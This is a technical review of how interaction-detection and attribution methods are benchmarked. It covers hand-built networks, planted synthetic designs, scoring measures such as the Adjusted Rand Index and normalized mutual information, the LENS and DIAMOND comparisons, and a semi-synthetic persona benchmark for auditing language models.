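The program uses a Gaussian copula to create features that are both evenly spread and correlated. It first draws independent normal values, then mixes them so that they have the desired correlations. Finally, it replaces each value with its percentile in the normal distribution and rescales the percentiles to run from −1 to 1. This last step changes the correlations by less than 0.05 here.

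In Setting II, *x*₁ has a correlation of about 0.3 with *x*₂, 0.55 with *x*₃ and 0.85 with *x*₄. Its correlation with *x*₇, which is irrelevant, is also 0.85. A method that treats correlation as interaction would report *x*₇ along with *x*₄, or even before *x*₂. The correlation between *x*₇ and *x*₄ is 0.8, so a trained model could also use *x*₇ in place of *x*₄.

The main results in *SAILS* exclude this possibility because they come from applying the method to the true formula, which does not contain *x*₇. The paper also applies the method to four kinds of trained model. One is a version of XGBoost that is allowed to combine only features that truly interact, which makes it a useful compromise between a formula and an ordinary model. It may not have learned every true interaction, but if the restriction works as intended, any false interaction the method reports is the method's mistake.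 For unrestricted models, *SAILS* acknowledges that the results are difficult to validate.

### Networks built by hand

Another way to know what a model contains is to set its weights by hand instead of training it. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of such neural networks, each with matching synthetic data, so the ground truth for the data is also the ground truth for the model.

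One of their networks has an interaction between a continuous feature *x* and a switch *c*, which is 0 or 1. The output is *w*₁*x* when the switch is off and *w*₂*x* when it is on. Lee and colleagues give the example of a credit score in which the importance of salary depends on whether the client is young or old. Written as one formula, the output is

*w*₁*x* + (*w*₂ − *w*₁)*xc*,

so the interaction is known exactly, and it disappears only when the two weights are equal.

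A network can compute this with units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If *R* is such a unit and *M* is a number much larger than any value of *x*, then *R*(*x* − *Mc*) − *R*(−*x* − *Mc*) equals *x* when *c* is 0. When *c* is 1, both inputs are far below zero, so the result is zero. A second pair of units, with 1 − *c* in place of *c*, gives zero when *c* is 0 and *x* when *c* is 1. The network multiplies the two results by *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds them. A network with several such pairs of features adds up their outputs. Each pair of features is then a planted module, although Lee and colleagues use the network to score the attributions of single features.

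Even when every weight is known, an answer key for attributions needs a further convention for dividing credit between interacting features. Suppose *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 3, *x* = 2 and *c* = 1, which gives an output of 6. *XAI-Units* computes its key by first setting *x* to zero, which removes the whole output, and then setting *c* to zero, which changes nothing, so *x* gets 6 and *c* gets 0. SHAP with zeros as reference values splits the interaction and gives them 4 and 2, so the test penalizes a correct SHAP calculation. A key that lists only the interacting pair {*x*, *c*} avoids this problem.

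Other networks in the collection compute logical AND and OR, which can join any number of features into one module. With large modules, however, a model can be accurate without using the features at all. If ten inputs are true or false at random, their AND is true in only one row out of 1,024 on average, so a model that always predicts "false" would be right almost every time.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones, so they also supply trained networks for comparison. In a network where one feature cancels another, gradient-based explanation methods made larger errors on the hand-built version than on the trained one. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, while the hand-built network concentrates it in a few.

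### The Modules of Influence designs

Moradi tests Modules of Influence on four kinds of synthetic data. In the first, called additive clusters, the target is

*Y* = *g*₁(*X* in module 1) + *g*₂(*X* in module 2) + … + noise.

Features in the same module have a correlation between 0 and 0.9, while features in different modules are nearly uncorrelated. Moradi varies the number and size of the modules, the correlation and the amount of noise. The functions *g* are either linear or smooth curves.

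With linear functions, the target is a weighted sum of all the features. The formula is the same whether the modules are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} or {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}, so only correlation shows which features belong together. A method that clusters the raw data can therefore earn full credit without using the model. A method that searches for interactions should report none, but it gets no credit for that correct answer. Moradi's range includes a correlation of zero, where a method can find the planted modules only by luck.

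Attributions add nothing in this case. For a linear model, SHAP with marginal replacement multiplies each feature's distance from its mean by the feature's weight, so two columns of attributions have the same correlation as the two features, apart from the sign. Moradi's default similarity even makes the modules harder to see, because two features with a correlation of 0.5 score 0.72, only slightly more than the 0.64 of two independent features. Smooth functions could add interactions if each *g* is a joint function of the module's features, but not if it is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Moradi does not specify which form *g* takes.

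The second design does contain interactions. Let *a* be 1 if every feature in the first module is positive, and 0 otherwise, and define *b* in the same way for the second module. The target, before noise, is *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. In ordinary arithmetic,

*a* XOR *b* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*.

Each of the first two terms involves only one module's features, but the product *ab* involves every feature in both modules. Under Tsang and colleagues' definition, all the features therefore form one interacting set, whereas Moradi's key lists two modules.

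The size of the modules affects how well the data support the two-module answer. The values in the table are for independent features that are positive half of the time, and the strength of a pair is the size of its term in the functional ANOVA.

| Features per module | Share of variance from terms that cross modules | Strength of a pair within a module, relative to a pair across modules |
|---|---|---|
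| 2 | 60% | 1 |
| 3 | 28% | 3 |
| 4 | 13% | 7 |

With four features per module, the planted modules are a reasonable summary of the function, since pairs within modules interact seven times as strongly as pairs across them. With two features per module, all six pairs interact equally strongly, and only the sign of the interaction differs. A method that ignores signs then has no basis for preferring the planted modules, and one that reports a single module of four features would be marked wrong even though it describes the function correctly.

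Moradi also keeps a separate record of which modules interact with each other. This allows a fairer score, because a method can get credit both for finding the modules and for finding the link between them. The third design also needs such a record, since it adds a few functions that span two modules. The fourth design repeats the others with different means or correlations in each environment, to see whether a method keeps finding the same modules. In the linear case, though, only the correlations define a module, so changing them can change the modules themselves.

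### Scores for lists and rankings

A method that returns a list of pairs can make two kinds of mistake, and most scores measure one or the other. Precision is the share of the reported pairs that are true. Recall, also called power, is the share of the true pairs that the method reports. The false discovery proportion is one minus the precision, or zero if the method reports nothing. The F1 score, which has nothing to do with the function F1, combines precision and recall into one number:

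F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A null design has no true pairs to find, so a single reported pair makes the false discovery proportion 1. The average proportion over many runs is therefore the share of runs in which the method reported any pair. Counting the reported pairs also shows whether a run produced one false alarm or forty.

Other methods return a ranking with no cutoff. Average precision scores such a ranking by computing the precision at the rank of each true pair and averaging the results. Suppose three of the 45 pairs among ten features are true, and a method ranks them 1st, 4th and 10th. The precisions at those ranks are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, so the average precision is 0.60.

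Tsang and colleagues instead score pairs by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true pair ranks above a randomly chosen false one. In the example, the AUC is 0.93, while the average precision is 0.60. If the experimenter adds 40 irrelevant features and the true pairs keep their places, the AUC rises to 0.998 because there are over a thousand more false pairs at the bottom of the ranking, but the average precision stays at 0.60. Average precision is therefore less misleading for someone who will read only the top of the list.

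For sets of more than two features, Tsang and colleagues count the true sets ranked above the first false one and divide by the total number of true sets. They ignore any reported set that is part of a larger true one. A false set at the top of the ranking reduces the score to zero.

### Whole sets or pairs

Xu and colleagues use a small example to show why it matters whether a score counts sets or pairs. The true module is {age, sex, weight, height}, and a method reports {age, sex, weight}. The reported set is wrong, so it earns nothing when the score counts whole sets. But it contains three of the six true pairs and no false ones, so its pairwise recall is 0.5 and its pairwise precision is 1. Xu and colleagues report both scores.

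The set score is the same for a near miss as for a random guess, so it is uninformative for large modules, which hardly any method recovers in full. But the pair score gives large modules far more weight than small ones. A module of ten features contains 45 pairs and a module of two contains one, so in a design with one of each, a method that recovers only the large module still has a pair recall of 98%.

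### Scores for partitions

Moradi compares the groups that Modules of Influence finds with the planted groups, using two scores designed for partitions. One of them, the Adjusted Rand Index, builds on the Rand index, which is the share of all feature pairs that are together in both partitions or apart in both.

Suppose the planted modules are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the method finds {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Six features make 15 pairs. Six of these pairs fall within a planted module, and three fall within a found module. Two pairs, {1, 2} and {5, 6}, do both, and eight do neither. The partitions therefore agree on ten pairs, and the Rand index is 10/15, or about 0.67.

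Much of this agreement is luck, since most pairs are apart in any partition with small groups. The adjusted version subtracts what chance would give. If *P* is the number of planted pairs, *F* the number of found pairs, *B* the number in both and *N* the number of all pairs, then

ARI = (*B* − *PF*/*N*) / ((*P* + *F*)/2 − *PF*/*N*).

Here *PF*/*N* = 6 × 3/15 = 1.2, the number of shared pairs expected from random groups of the same sizes. The index is (2 − 1.2)/(4.5 − 1.2) = 0.24. A perfect match scores 1, and random groups score 0 on average.

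Random pairing would match this method's score of 0.24 in 60% of cases. Of the 15 ways to divide six features into three pairs, nine score exactly 0.24 against these planted modules and the other six score −0.36. A test on six features therefore needs many repetitions before a score like this can show that a method does better than chance.

Moradi's other score, Normalized Mutual Information, comes from information theory. The entropy *H* of a partition is the average number of bits needed to state which group a feature is in. It is 1 bit for two equal groups and 1.58 bits for three. The mutual information *I* is the number of bits that knowing a feature's found group saves in stating its planted group. In the example, the found group settles the matter for features 1, 2, 5 and 6 and leaves it completely open for 3 and 4, so the saving averages two thirds of a bit. The usual normalized version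 divides this by the mean of the two entropies:

NMI = *I* / ((*H*(found) + *H*(planted))/2) = 0.67/1.29 = 0.52.

The next table compares this result with three others for the same planted modules. The set F1 counts only groups of two or more features.

| Found groups | Rand | ARI | NMI | Pair F1 | Set F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0 |
| {1,2,3}, {4}, {5}, {6} | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
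| Six single features | 0.60 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| One group of six | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |

All five scores rank the second row first, but they order the rest differently. Pair F1 ranks one big group above the three pairs, because putting every feature in one group gives perfect recall. NMI ranks finding no modules (six single features) above the three pairs.

### The bias of mutual information

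The high score for single features reflects a general fault in the measure. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) shows that putting every object in its own group always gives the largest possible mutual information, whatever the true groups are. When each feature has its own label, a table matching found labels to planted groups contains the entire answer, and the standard formula does not account for the information in that table.

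Random groups also score above zero on average. Chance agreement raises some scores, and no negative scores offset them because mutual information can't be negative. In the example with six features, a random division into three pairs has an average NMI of 0.31.

A third problem is that dividing by the mean of the two entropies can reverse the order of two results, even when both are compared with the same planted groups, because the mean depends on the found partition. Jerdee and colleagues recommend dividing by the entropy of the planted partition alone. But this makes the first problem worse unless the mutual information is also corrected, since the six single features would then score a perfect 1. One correction subtracts the average score of random partitions with the same group sizes. Jerdee and colleagues prefer the reduced mutual information, which subtracts the information needed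 to describe the table.

They tested how much this matters on artificial networks with known communities. One of the algorithms maximizes modularity, which Modules of Influence also relies on, and has a setting that controls community size. When set to favour small communities, it found far too many in networks that had only a few large ones. The standard NMI still mostly ranked this result above that of the same algorithm with the normal setting, while the reduced version did the opposite. In networks whose communities were too weak for any algorithm to detect, the standard NMI gave the algorithm with the small-community setting a positive score, while most of the other measures showed that it had failed. Using NMI to choose the size of feature modules would risk the same mistake, so the Adjusted Rand Index or a corrected mutual information is safer.

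### Features that do not fit a partition

Adjusting for chance does not help with irrelevant features. A partition score requires every feature to have a planted group, but irrelevant features have none. The experimenter can put them all in one leftover group or give each its own group, and this choice can decide the result.

The same output can get very different scores on the Adjusted Rand Index, depending on how irrelevant features are treated. Suppose a method returns a module of 43 irrelevant features, like the leftover module in Moradi's worked example, and repeats the mistakes of the six-feature case, finding {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} instead of the two planted modules. The index is 0.99 if the key also puts the 43 features in one group, because the 903 pairs inside that group outweigh all the others. It is −0.01 if the key lists the 43 features singly, and 0.24 if only the six relevant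 features are scored.

Null designs are the extreme case of this problem. Their key consists only of single features, so *P* and *B* are both zero, and the index is zero for every answer that groups anything, whether it wrongly joins two features or all of them.

Overlapping modules cause a different problem, because no partition can represent both pairs in *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₃ without also joining 1 and 3. Using a partition score therefore means merging the pairs or dropping one, which changes the ground truth. Scoring pairs of features avoids this. Under pair scoring, the answer {1, 2, 3} has a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/3, while {1, 2} with feature 3 left out has a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1. Pair scores also handle irrelevant features, since any reported pair that contains one is false.

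## What methods recover from planted data

### Modules of Influence

Moradi compared four ways of grouping features on the planted designs. Two build networks from SHAP interaction scores or raw correlations. Another uses PCA or ICA, which summarize the data as a few weighted combinations of features, and assigns each feature to the combination where it has the most weight.

| Method | Adjusted Rand Index | Normalized Mutual Information |
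|---|---|---|
| Modules of Influence | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |
| Network of SHAP interactions | 0.69 ± 0.08 | 0.63 ± 0.05 |
| Network of raw correlations | 0.52 ± 0.10 | 0.49 ± 0.07 |
| PCA/ICA groups | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.42 ± 0.07 |

If the planted modules are three groups of five features and a method puts one feature in the wrong group, its Adjusted Rand Index is 0.79.

The lead over the SHAP interaction network is uncertain. The 95% intervals, based on three random seeds, overlap at 0.72 to 0.84 and 0.61 to 0.77. If the two results are independent, the interval for the difference is about −0.01 to 0.19. Moradi's protocol specifies a paired rank test across seeds, but with three pairs the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.25. The lead over raw correlations is larger, and those intervals do not overlap.

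The lead is also hard to interpret because the table gives one average over all the synthetic data. The linear design contains nothing for the SHAP interaction network to find, so the network's average depends on how many datasets of each kind Moradi included. Moradi also lists clustering the attribution columns directly, without a network, as a baseline, but the recovery table has no score for it. That score would show whether building a network adds anything to the attributions.

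### Ranking pairs

Gao and Sun ran a broader comparison, but of feature pairs, not whole modules. They first compared rankings on twelve test functions (F1 to F10, a standard benchmark by Friedman and one smooth function), each with 10,000 rows and 32 random seeds. Recall@15 is the share of true pairs that appear in the top 15. None of F1 to F10 has more than 15 true pairs, so a perfect ranking scores 1 on all of them.

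LENS ranks pairs by interaction energy, the part of the variance in a pair's table of averaged predictions that comes from the interaction (625 in the house-price example). The squared H-statistic, H², divides this energy by the table's total variance.

| Score | Model | Recall@15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy (LENS) | XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| TreeSHAP interactions | XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.88 |
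| H² | XGBoost | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Interaction energy (LENS) | Neural network | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Integrated Hessians uses a network's second derivatives, and Neural Interaction Detection uses its weights. Interaction energy needs only predictions, yet it does as well as the best scores that use the model's internals. Gao and Sun also ran six published implementations of other methods. Archipelago, the four-corner method described earlier, had a Recall@15 of 0.77, and the other five ranged from 0.44 to 0.87. A package that computes H-statistics scored 0.46, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the 0.48 in the table.

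Neural Interaction Detection looks worse here than in the paper that introduced it, where Tsang and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.92. Part of the gap arises because AUC is the more lenient measure. Differences in training may explain some of the rest. Tsang and colleagues penalize large weights so that unneeded connections shrink, and one version of their network has small side networks that fit the main effects. The side networks raised the AUC on F4 from 0.85 to 0.996, because an ordinary network had fitted main effects as if they were interactions. They lowered it on F6 from 0.98 to 0.70. F6 contains the square root of *x*₈² + *x*₉² + *x*₁₀², which three separate parabolas approximate well, so the side networks learned most of a true interaction as main effects.

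### Why H² misranks pairs

H² fails because of its denominator. Gao and Sun show this with four independent features that are each +1 or −1 with equal frequency. The true function is 10*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂, and the fitted model has picked up a small error:

*f* = 10*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *ε* *x*₃*x*₄,

where *ε* shrinks towards zero as the model improves. For *x*₁ and *x*₂, the last term averages out and leaves this table.

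| | *x*₂ = −1 | *x*₂ = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = −1 | −9 | −11 |
| *x*₁ = +1 | 9 | 11 |

The average square of the four cells is 101. The main effect of *x*₁ accounts for 100 and the interaction for 1, so H² is 1/101. The table for *x*₃ and *x*₄ contains only *ε* and −*ε*. These two features have no main effects, so H² is *ε*²/*ε*² = 1, however small *ε* is. H² therefore ranks the error above the true interaction even when the model is nearly perfect. Interaction energy is 1 for the true pair and *ε*² for the error, so it ranks them correctly whenever *ε* is below 1.

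Let *M* be the variance that the main effects contribute to a pair's table and *I* the variance from the interaction. Then H² = *I*/(*M* + *I*), which depends only on the ratio *M*/*I*. A pair with a weaker interaction than another therefore gets a higher H² whenever its *M*/*I* is smaller.

This can happen often in fitted models, because irrelevant features have almost flat tables and whatever slight variation remains can have any shape. In 96 XGBoost runs, Gao and Sun found that 88% of the false pairs in the top 15 by H² joined two irrelevant features. When interaction energy correctly ranked a true pair above a false one, H² ranked them wrongly 7.5% of the time. At that rate, about 32 of the 425 false pairs in F4 with 30 features would rank above a typical true pair. In one run of F4, the ten true pairs had the ten highest energies, but only five of them were in the top 15 by H². The other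 ten places went to pairs of irrelevant features, whose energies were at least ten thousand times smaller than that of the weakest true pair.

Oh's results fit this explanation, although Oh did not test it. Besides failing on neural networks, H² had a precision of only 0.54 on XGBoost, although it was perfect on random forests. H² still reasonably measures how much of two features' joint effect is interaction, but it can't rank pairs whose joint effects differ greatly in size. A benchmark without irrelevant features or strong main effects would hide this problem.

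### Knowing where to cut the list

Even a good ranking does not show where the true pairs end. F10 has six true pairs, so even if a method ranks those six first, nine of its top 15 are false. A null design has no true pairs, so the correct list is empty, but every ranking still has a top pair.

Gao and Sun tested this second skill with methods that return a list. Their sparse design has the target

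1.5*x*₀*x*₁ + *x*₂*x*₃ + 0.75*x*₄*x*₅ + sin *x*₆ + 0.5*x*₇² + 0.5*x*₈ + noise,

with 20,000 rows of independent, normally distributed features. With 50 features, three of the 1,225 possible pairs are true. One null design keeps only the three main effects. The other has main effects in *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₄, and adds near-copies of *x*₀ and *x*₁, so it also tests whether a method mistakes correlation for interaction.

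The comparison includes DIAMOND, which Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*. DIAMOND uses decoy features to choose the cutoff, while LENS keeps a pair only if a second model reproduces it strongly enough. The table gives averages over 20 runs with 50 features.

| Method | Sparse: pairs returned | Sparse: false discovery proportion | Sparse: power | Null: runs with any pair | Correlated null: runs with any pair |
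|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, XGBoost | 3.0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 10% | 5% |
| LENS, neural network | 3.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 15% |
| DIAMOND, XGBoost | 4.0 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 90% | 90% |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 65% | 90% |
| FAST | 20.0 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 30% | 60% |
| H² with refits | 73.5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| iLOCO-Split | 399.1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 45% | 15% |
| iLOCO-MP | 487.6 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

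The last four methods found all three true interactions in every run, but their lists also included many false ones. On power alone, they would rank above DIAMOND.

The four methods fail for different reasons. FAST adds pairs to an additive model and uses the error on validation data to choose how many to keep. In every sparse run it kept 20, the most that Gao and Sun allowed. In 83% of its false pairs, one feature has a main effect, and the extra term lowers the error by fitting curvature that the additive part missed. Tsang and colleagues choose a cutoff in a similar way, adding interactions until an additive model predicts as well as the full network, so their lists may have the same weakness.

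The iLOCO methods measure how the prediction error changes when one feature of a pair, the other, or both are left out. iLOCO-Split trains a separate model for each case. These models differ slightly even when the missing features are irrelevant, and the test counts the differences as interaction. iLOCO-MP trains thousands of small models on random subsets of the rows and features. Leaving out one feature changes how often the others appear, which shifts the predictions even when the true function is additive.

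The usual test for H² compares its value in the fitted model with its values in models refitted to simulated additive data. With 100 refits, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, which is far too large to survive a correction for testing 1,225 pairs, and the test returned no pairs in any of 440 runs. Gao and Sun calculate that three pairs would survive only with about 63,000 refits. They therefore replaced the exact p-values with a normal approximation, and the same score then returned the 74 pairs in the table.

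LENS avoids both extremes. On the two null designs with 10, 30 or 50 features, its XGBoost version returned a pair in 7 of 120 runs, and never more than one. Gao and Sun also cut the interaction-energy ranking of a single XGBoost model at the length LENS had chosen. This gave the same false discovery proportion and power as LENS on every synthetic design, so LENS's advantage there comes entirely from the length of its lists. The single model's ranking already had the true pairs at the top, but it had no rule for stopping after three. A well-chosen length does not exclude correlated copies, which both LENS with XGBoost and DIAMOND reported as interactions.

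### DIAMOND and its decoys

DIAMOND is designed to estimate the share of false pairs at every cutoff. It gives each feature a decoy, called a knockoff. Swapping any features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged, but the knockoffs carry no information about the target beyond what the original features give. DIAMOND then trains one model on the originals and knockoffs together and scores every pair. A pair that contains a knockoff can't be a true interaction, so the number of such pairs with high scores indicates how many original pairs score highly by chance.

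The counting needs some care, because a false pair may contain one relevant feature or none. If neither feature matters, each could equally well be an original or a knockoff, which gives four equally likely combinations. One of the four has two originals and one has two knockoffs, so these two kinds of pair should be equally common. If one feature is relevant and the other is not, the irrelevant one is equally likely to be an original or a knockoff. Let *K* be the number of pairs above the cutoff with at least one knockoff, and *KK* the number with two. The estimated number of false original pairs is then

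*KK* + (*K* − 3*KK*) = *K* − 2*KK*.

Suppose 24 original pairs score above the cutoff, along with 6 pairs that contain at least one knockoff. One of those 6 pairs contains two knockoffs. The estimate is 6 − 2 = 4 false pairs out of 24, or 17%. This is below the 20% target set by Chen and colleagues, so DIAMOND would accept the cutoff.

The estimate works only if false original pairs score no higher than pairs with knockoffs. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary interaction scores violate this condition because they favour pairs whose features are each important on their own. DIAMOND therefore predicts each pair's score from the importance of its two features and subtracts that prediction from the actual score. Without this correction, the method failed to control false discoveries.

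With the correction, it succeeded on F1 to F10. Chen and colleagues used 30 features, 20 of them irrelevant, and repeated each test 20 times. The average share of false pairs stayed below the target with neural networks, transformers, tree ensembles and several other models. Gao and Sun confirmed this with the official code, finding a false discovery proportion of 0.07 with XGBoost and 0.10 with a neural network.

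Chen and colleagues also report that DIAMOND tolerates invalid knockoffs, which they made by shuffling each feature separately. Because the features in F1 to F10 are independent, a shuffled copy has the right distribution and no link to the target, so it is already close to a valid knockoff. The test therefore provides little evidence about bad knockoffs for correlated features, where shuffling would destroy the correlations that a knockoff has to reproduce.

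DIAMOND showed a more serious weakness on the null designs. Every pair in these designs is false, so with a target of 20%, DIAMOND should return anything in at most one run in five. With XGBoost, it returned something in 90% of runs with 50 features and, on the design with independent features, in 40% of runs with only 10. A stricter target of 5% did not change these figures.

In 96% of the false pairs, both features had main effects. Gao and Sun explain that XGBoost spreads a little of the curved effects sin *x*₆ and 0.5*x*₇² over the pair *x*₆ and *x*₇. The knockoffs have no effects to spread, so no pair with a knockoff scores as highly. The counting argument covers only false pairs with at least one irrelevant feature, so it does not apply to such a pair. Only the correction for importance could have removed it, and the correction was not enough on these designs.

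F1 to F10 are less likely to reveal this problem. Each has ten features that can matter, and between 6 and 15 of the 45 pairs among them count as true interactions. Two important features therefore have a fair chance of being a true pair, and any false pair is listed alongside true ones. A method that succeeds on F1 to F10 may still fail on data without interactions.

### An audit of the F1 to F10 labels

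LENS returned no false pairs on F1 to F10 but found only 62% of the true pairs with XGBoost and 66% with a neural network. Gao and Sun traced most of the misses to weak interactions in the answer key. They used the formulas to compute each true pair's strength, defined as the typical size of the interaction after averaging over the other features, divided by the function's standard deviation.

The key marks 104 pairs as true, but 40 of them have a strength below 2%. Gao and Sun call the other 64 material. The neural-network version of LENS found all 64 and no other pairs, so the lengths of its lists show how the material pairs are distributed.

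| Function | Pairs marked true | Material pairs |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 11 | 7 |
| F2 | 11 | 7 |
| F3 | 9 | 9 |
| F4 | 10 | 10 |
| F5 | 8 | 7 |
| F6 | 8 | 2 |
| F7 | 14 | 3 |
| F8 | 12 | 9 |
| F9 | 15 | 4 |
| F10 | 6 | 6 |

F6, F7 and F9 account for 28 of the 40 weak pairs. A method's average score on the suite therefore depends heavily on three functions whose answer keys consist mostly of interactions that hardly affect the output.

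Splitting larger terms into pairs produced 38 of the 40. F7, for example, contains the term −1/(1 + (*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆*x*₇*x*₈)²). Chen and colleagues draw every feature from the range 0 to 1, and the product of five such numbers is usually tiny, so the term stays close to −1. The key still lists all ten pairs of these five features as true. Each pair's interaction has a standard deviation of about 0.003. The formula also includes the sum of all ten features, which has a standard deviation of 0.91.

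A pair can also be weak because another term is large. In F6, one term is the exponential of |*x*₃ + *x*₄| + 1, which ranges from 2.7 to 20. The cosine of *x*₅ + *x*₆ − *x*₈ ranges only from −0.42 to 1, so its three pairs have little influence on the total. Without the exponential, the same pairs could have a material influence.

The formulas show that the remaining two pairs have no interaction at all. The first is *x*₆ and *x*₇ in F5, which contains |*x*₆ + *x*₇|. Tsang and colleagues drew these features from between −1 and 1, where the four-corner sum for this term is 2 − 0 − 0 + 2 = 4. Chen and colleagues kept the formula and the labels but changed the range to between 0 and 1. On that range *x*₆ + *x*₇ is never negative, so the absolute value has no effect and the term is additive. The other pair is *x*₃ and *x*₆ in F7, which appear together only in max(*x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₆, 0). On the new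 range this term always equals *x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₆, in which *x*₃ and *x*₆ do not interact. Both labels were correct for the original data but became false when the range changed.

The results on F5 agree with this. LENS, FAST and H² each found seven of the eight marked pairs. If the answer key lists *x*₆ and *x*₇ as a pair, all three methods lose credit for omitting it, even though the two features do not interact.

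The other 38 labels are not wrong in the same way, because a faint interaction still counts as an interaction under the definition of Tsang and colleagues. Whether a method should find it depends on what the user wants to know.

### Counting only material pairs

Restricting the key to the 64 material pairs changes the power of every method. The table gives averages over the ten functions.

| Method | False discovery proportion | Power, all marked pairs | Power, material pairs |
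|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, XGBoost | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| LENS, neural network | 0.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, XGBoost | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| FAST | 0.51 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| H² with refits | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Gao and Sun chose the 2% threshold themselves, and LENS uses the same threshold to decide which pairs to report. The restricted key thus removes the pairs that LENS is built to leave out. LENS's perfect score with the neural network mainly shows that the network had learned the functions well and that the threshold worked as intended.

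The comparison with DIAMOND depends less on the threshold. If the key includes every pair above 1%, LENS finds 76% to 81% of them and DIAMOND finds 38%. With the full key, LENS also finds about twice as many pairs as DIAMOND. DIAMOND misses a third of even the strongest pairs, which the threshold for weak pairs cannot explain.

The threshold matters more for the null designs. Gao and Sun chose 2% after trying LENS on three pilot seeds, which they left out of the results so that the threshold wasn't tuned on the runs they reported. But the pilot data came from the same kinds of design as the final tests, so 2% may suit these formulas better than others. With a threshold of 1% and 50 features, LENS returned false pairs in 25% to 70% of null runs, depending on the design and model. DIAMOND did worse in each of the four comparisons, at 65% to 90%. With no minimum strength, LENS returned false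 pairs in every null run with 50 features.

With a 5% threshold, the null lists are empty, but the power of LENS with XGBoost on the material pairs falls from 0.91 to 0.64. The 2% threshold works well here because the planted interactions are far stronger than the errors of the fitted models. In the sparse design, a true pair typically reproduces 24% of the spread of the predictions, while the false pairs that appear without a threshold reproduce about 0.1%. This gap may be narrower in real data.

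## Planting interactions in real data

Formulas such as F1 to F10 leave out much of what makes real data difficult. In Gao and Sun's sparse design, every feature follows the same bell curve and the noise has the same typical size in every row. Real features can be skewed, restricted to a few values or correlated in irregular ways, and some rows are noisier than others. *Semiparametric efficient estimation of small genetic effects in large-scale population cohorts*, which studies genetic interactions, warns that conclusions from simple simulations may therefore not hold for real data.

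Semi-synthetic data narrow this gap by keeping part of a real dataset and replacing the rest with data the experimenter controls. *Evaluating Statistical Methods Using Plasmode Data Sets* uses "plasmode" for data that derive from real data but have some known truth.

The simplest way to plant interactions is to keep the real features and generate an artificial target. *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (2022) does this to test whether methods can find the features that interact with a treatment by changing its effect. It could not reuse the established semi-synthetic datasets in its field because their creators had not recorded which features change the effect. A more ambitious version also keeps the real main effects and noise, and removes only the interactions.

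### Ten thousand personas

Rahul and colleagues built a benchmark of the second kind to check audits of language models. They wrote descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indian people, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. Language models then rated each fictional person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression. An analysis can use the individual answers or nine summary scores, one per trait.

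The answer key covers pairs of values, such as "woman" and "Muslim", which are more specific than pairs of features, such as gender and religion. Each pair of values defines a subgroup, and Rahul and colleagues test the 738 subgroups that contain at least 50 personas. They assigned most attributes independently to make the subgroups large enough, so the benchmark's correlations between features are not realistic, although its effects and noise are.

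The construction starts from an additive prediction. A small example has two attributes that a persona either has or lacks, 800 personas in each of the four combinations, and these average anxiety scores.

| | Without second attribute | With second attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Without first attribute | 10 | 12 |
| With first attribute | 13 | 17 |

The overall average is 13. The first attribute adds 2 points and the second adds 1.5, so personas with both would average 16.5 if the effects only added. They average 17, and the extra 0.5 is the interaction.

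Each persona's answer differs from the prediction by a residual. The next step flips the sign of each residual with probability one half and adds it back to the prediction. Before the flips, the residuals of personas with both attributes averaged +0.5. About half of them change sign, so the group's average answer returns to about 16.5. If answers within a group typically vary by 2 points, the new average typically differs from 16.5 by only 0.07. The flips preserve the main effects and the size of each persona's residual.

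The last step plants interactions by adding a chosen shift, measured in standard deviations of the residuals, to every persona in a few subgroups. Some datasets get no shift and serve as null designs.

Rahul and colleagues build these datasets from the answers of three language models. Their main generator computes the additive prediction from group averages. Two others use a fitted regression, and one flips the residuals while the other shuffles them across personas.

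### Distance is not interaction

Auditors commonly infer an interaction when a subgroup lies farther from a reference group than either of its identities does alone. In an example from Rahul and colleagues, a model rates women three points higher on anxiety than the reference, Hindu men, and rates Muslims four points higher on depression. If the two effects add, Muslim women are rated three points higher on anxiety and four points higher on depression. Their distance from the reference is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is more than 3 or 4, so the criterion is met even though there is no interaction.

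The combined distance can easily exceed the separate ones. For two effects of equal size, it does so whenever the angle between them is less than 120°. In the benchmark data without interactions, about three quarters of the subgroups met the criterion on the nine summary scores.

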